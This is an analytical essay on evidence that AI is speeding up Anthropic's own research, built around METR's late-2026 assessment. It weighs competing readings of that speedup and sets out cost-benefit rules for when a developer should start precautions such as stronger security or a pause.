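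He then expected horizons to double every 170 days. That rate predicts a horizon of 4.8 hours by the release of Opus 4.6 if we start from GPT-5's score on the old suite, which is below METR's interval for Opus 4.6. It predicts about 7.5 hours, well within the interval, if we start from GPT-5's score on version 1.1, the suite METR used for Opus 4.6. His predicted pace was probably too slow, but comparing scores from different versions of the suite makes his error look much larger.

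Greenblatt later identified a larger error that had little to do with the pace. He had expected models' horizons to be four times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer.

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of a company's human AI researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

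Zvi, who blogs as thezvi, agrees with the direction of the revisions but thinks some people are now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He also thinks many of the revisions came months late, because the companies' own statements already pointed that way. Both complaints can be fair, since people who ignore a series of moderate signals may have to make one large correction when a source they trust confirms them.

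If the November estimate of 1.7 is right, a large revision was reasonable, since a model that gave the outcome a 4% chance probably has something wrong with it. But the forecast date depends heavily on that estimate. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs that matched it, the median arrival was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later, because the two estimates together implied slower growth than the November estimate alone.

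## Acting before confirmation arrives

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026, about 13 months after the speedup seems to have begun. A developer that waited for such confirmation before improving its security would have been unprepared during those months. But acting on weaker evidence means sometimes preparing for a speedup that doesn't happen, so a developer needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to act on.

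### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. Acting costs C for certain, and not acting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C/L

If a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss, the developer should act whenever the probability of that loss is above 5%. At exactly 5%, 19 of every 20 such precautions turn out to be unnecessary. The 20 precautions cost $200 million and avert one loss of $200 million, so the developer breaks even.

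Statistical tests typically require waiting until a 95% interval excludes the old pace. This protects researchers from announcing a change that didn't happen, but it doesn't account for the consequences of failing to prepare for a real one.

L must include only the loss that the precaution would avert. If the $10 million precaution would prevent only a tenth of the $200 million in harm, the required probability rises from 5% to 50%. Without this condition, the rule would justify almost any expense against a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely. Nobody can estimate L well for advanced AI, so the rule is more useful for comparing precautions than for calculating an exact threshold.

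The rule also compares acting now only with never acting, but a developer can often wait for the next result. Suppose that result is two months away and has an even chance of showing that the $10 million precaution is unnecessary. Waiting then saves $5 million on average. If the delay adds a 2% chance of the $200 million loss, it costs $4 million on average, so waiting is slightly better. At 3% the delay costs $6 million, so acting now is better. Faster progress raises that chance, which leaves the developer less time to wait for better evidence.

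### Setting a warning level

A warning level is a capability below the dangerous one, at which preparation has to begin. Suppose a developer wants a safeguard in place before its models reach a one-month (167-hour) horizon. Installing it takes three months, and confirming that a model has passed any given horizon takes four. The developer must therefore set its warning level seven months ahead:

warning level = 167 / 2^(delay / doubling time)

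| Doubling time | Warning level | Horizon when the safeguard is ready, if the developer first confirms 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 84 hours | 330 hours |
| 4 months | 50 hours | 560 hours |
| 2 months | 15 hours | 1,900 hours |

At the fastest pace, a developer that waited to confirm the milestone would not have its safeguard until its models had a time horizon of almost a working year.

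The developer could instead act on the first estimate, which might come one month after a model is ready. The total delay is then four months, so with a four-month doubling time the safeguard is late if the model's true horizon is already above 84 hours. If C/L is 10% and the estimate has a standard error of half a doubling, the developer should act once the estimate reaches about 54 hours, because the true horizon then has a 10% chance of being above 84 hours.

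Uncertainty about the pace further lowers the level at which the developer should act. If there is a one-in-five chance that the doubling time has fallen to two months, that level is about 40 hours, even though the developer still thinks four months is more likely.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's assessment took 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and the equivalent of two or three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

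METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous.

On the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate, which uses benchmarks alone, looks more precise, but according to Brinsa the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

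The difference is large for the one-month question. Suppose growth in time horizons speeds up in proportion to the index, starting from a four-month doubling time. Four doublings would have taken 16 months at the old pace. They would take about 8 months at 1.9 times that pace, 12 at 1.3 times and 5 at 3 times.

The public record lacked three internal Anthropic models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Adding data from unreleased models raised the estimated speedup to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. METR relied on Anthropic's scores because it did not ask to test these models itself.

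Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions, but without the redacted evidence, forecasters have to treat them largely as expert opinion.

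### Did the pace really change?

METR thinks the pace changed and has stayed high. The later internal models are the best public evidence against a single jump at Claude Mythos.

The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks a one-time jump explains much of the increase. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a single large gain. After allowing for that gain, he gets a speedup of 1.4. Rodriguez reports his estimate in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

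After one year, METR's and Ord's readings put Anthropic at the same level. On METR's reading, it made 1.9 years of progress at the old pace, at a steady rate, while on Ord's it made 1.4 years' worth and got a jump worth another half year. The readings differ about the following year, which would bring 1.9 years of progress on METR's and 1.4 on Ord's.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a constant average rate and still arrive in large steps. A trend measured from shortly before such a step will look too steep. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted. He may well be right, but his reply can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR's judgment.

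Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of Anthropic's speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, or its earlier scores may have been too low. If its true earlier rate was a third higher than measured, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the speedup against public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

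If Anthropic is speeding up because it is catching up with other developers, the speedup should fade once it has caught up. The speedup would still give Anthropic less time to prepare, but it would be a poor basis for forecasting the whole industry.

Greater spending could also have helped in ways other than buying training compute. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. That argument seems weak for hiring, because a fast-growing company can keep adding researchers for a year.

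Some acceleration at Anthropic is very likely, since even the skeptical readings give about 1.4. A lasting doubling is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

### Did AI cause it?

Evidence that progress sped up doesn't show that AI did the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the time the first reasoning models appeared, and notes that within the same few months, developers used more computing power on each answer, used more reinforcement learning in later training, and built models that write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could have sped up progress without AI doing research.

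METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the total speedup is a factor of 2 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7, and other causes multiply it by 1.15 to 1.2.

Some of the evidence for a large AI contribution is fairly direct. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. The speedup also began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. By August, Claude was carrying out about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. But the timing is only suggestive, and doing a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make the rest go faster.

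Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, they reported that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even the earlier reports of a fourfold gain met with doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a true fourfold gain would be as useful as every employee working four hours for each hour that passes, including time spent thinking and in meetings.

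Code output is easier to count but almost as hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

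A large gain in one part of the work can also produce a much smaller gain overall. Suppose coding takes half the time of a research project, and AI makes it eight times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the project takes 56% of its original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. The polls and code counts are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with a smaller one.

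### The disputed early warning threshold

Anthropic's own warning level is based on the pace of research instead of a time horizon. According to Rodriguez, the company reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The company changed this threshold between its February report and its August *Risk Report* (2026).

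In its public August report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

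METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thinks Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall.

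In a May review of the February report, METR (2026) had raised a related problem. It agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Part of the dispute may come from how "two years of progress in one" is defined. It could mean that research moves twice as fast as it used to, or twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim in the second way. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration and the causes multiply, research has to move about 2.4 times as fast as it used to before AI alone doubles the pace.

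By a rough calculation, METR's two ranges imply a 40% to 50% chance that in October Anthropic was moving at least twice as fast as before. If we treat METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval, the chance that AI alone had doubled the pace was perhaps 10% to 30%. Under either definition, a central estimate of 1.97 is weak grounds for acting as if the threshold is still far away.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on the day METR published that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress and where Anthropic stood against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's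 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then addressed the question directly in a filing for its stock market listing. The company said it now considers the threshold crossed, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it was still evaluating the implications. The filing doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold, but it does show how quickly the assessment changed from "not yet crossed" to "already crossed".

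METR gave its judgment about the July models 16 weeks after July 15. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months did before, and by then Anthropic had finished training two newer models. An outside review that starts only after the developer has reported will usually be at least one model behind.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms are expensive for a company like Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so a developer that stopped for four months could lose its whole lead over them. Anthropic has warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It also told them it may have lost revenue by limiting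 the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports.

If a careful developer slows down and less careful ones don't, the most capable models may come from companies with weaker safeguards. The developer has to include that safety risk in C as well. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* that Anthropic's research arm has argued for keeping open the option to slow or pause frontier development. A developer loses less by pausing if its competitors pause too, so a joint pause is worth taking at a lower probability than a solo one.

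Improving security too early differs from pausing unnecessarily, because the developer will probably need the better security soon anyway. If a security program costs $20 million a year and begins six months early, the false alarm costs about $10 million, but most of the work remains useful when the danger arrives. Revenue lost during an unnecessary pause isn't recovered in the same way.

Crossing a warning threshold also doesn't always lead to a loss. Suppose crossing Anthropic's threshold without precautions has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a serious loss. If the threshold means twice the old pace, a 40% to 50% chance of having crossed it means a 4% to 5% chance of the loss. Under the other definition, a 10% to 30% chance of having crossed it means a 1% to 3% chance of the loss. A security program with a C/L of 1% is worthwhile under both definitions, but a pause with a C/L of 4% is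 worthwhile only under the first.

Developers can limit the damage from false alarms by deciding in advance what would end a precaution. For the speedup at Anthropic, the condition might be that the next two large models return to the old trend. When a precaution is this easy to end, developers should be willing to start it before anyone can be sure that the pace has changed.
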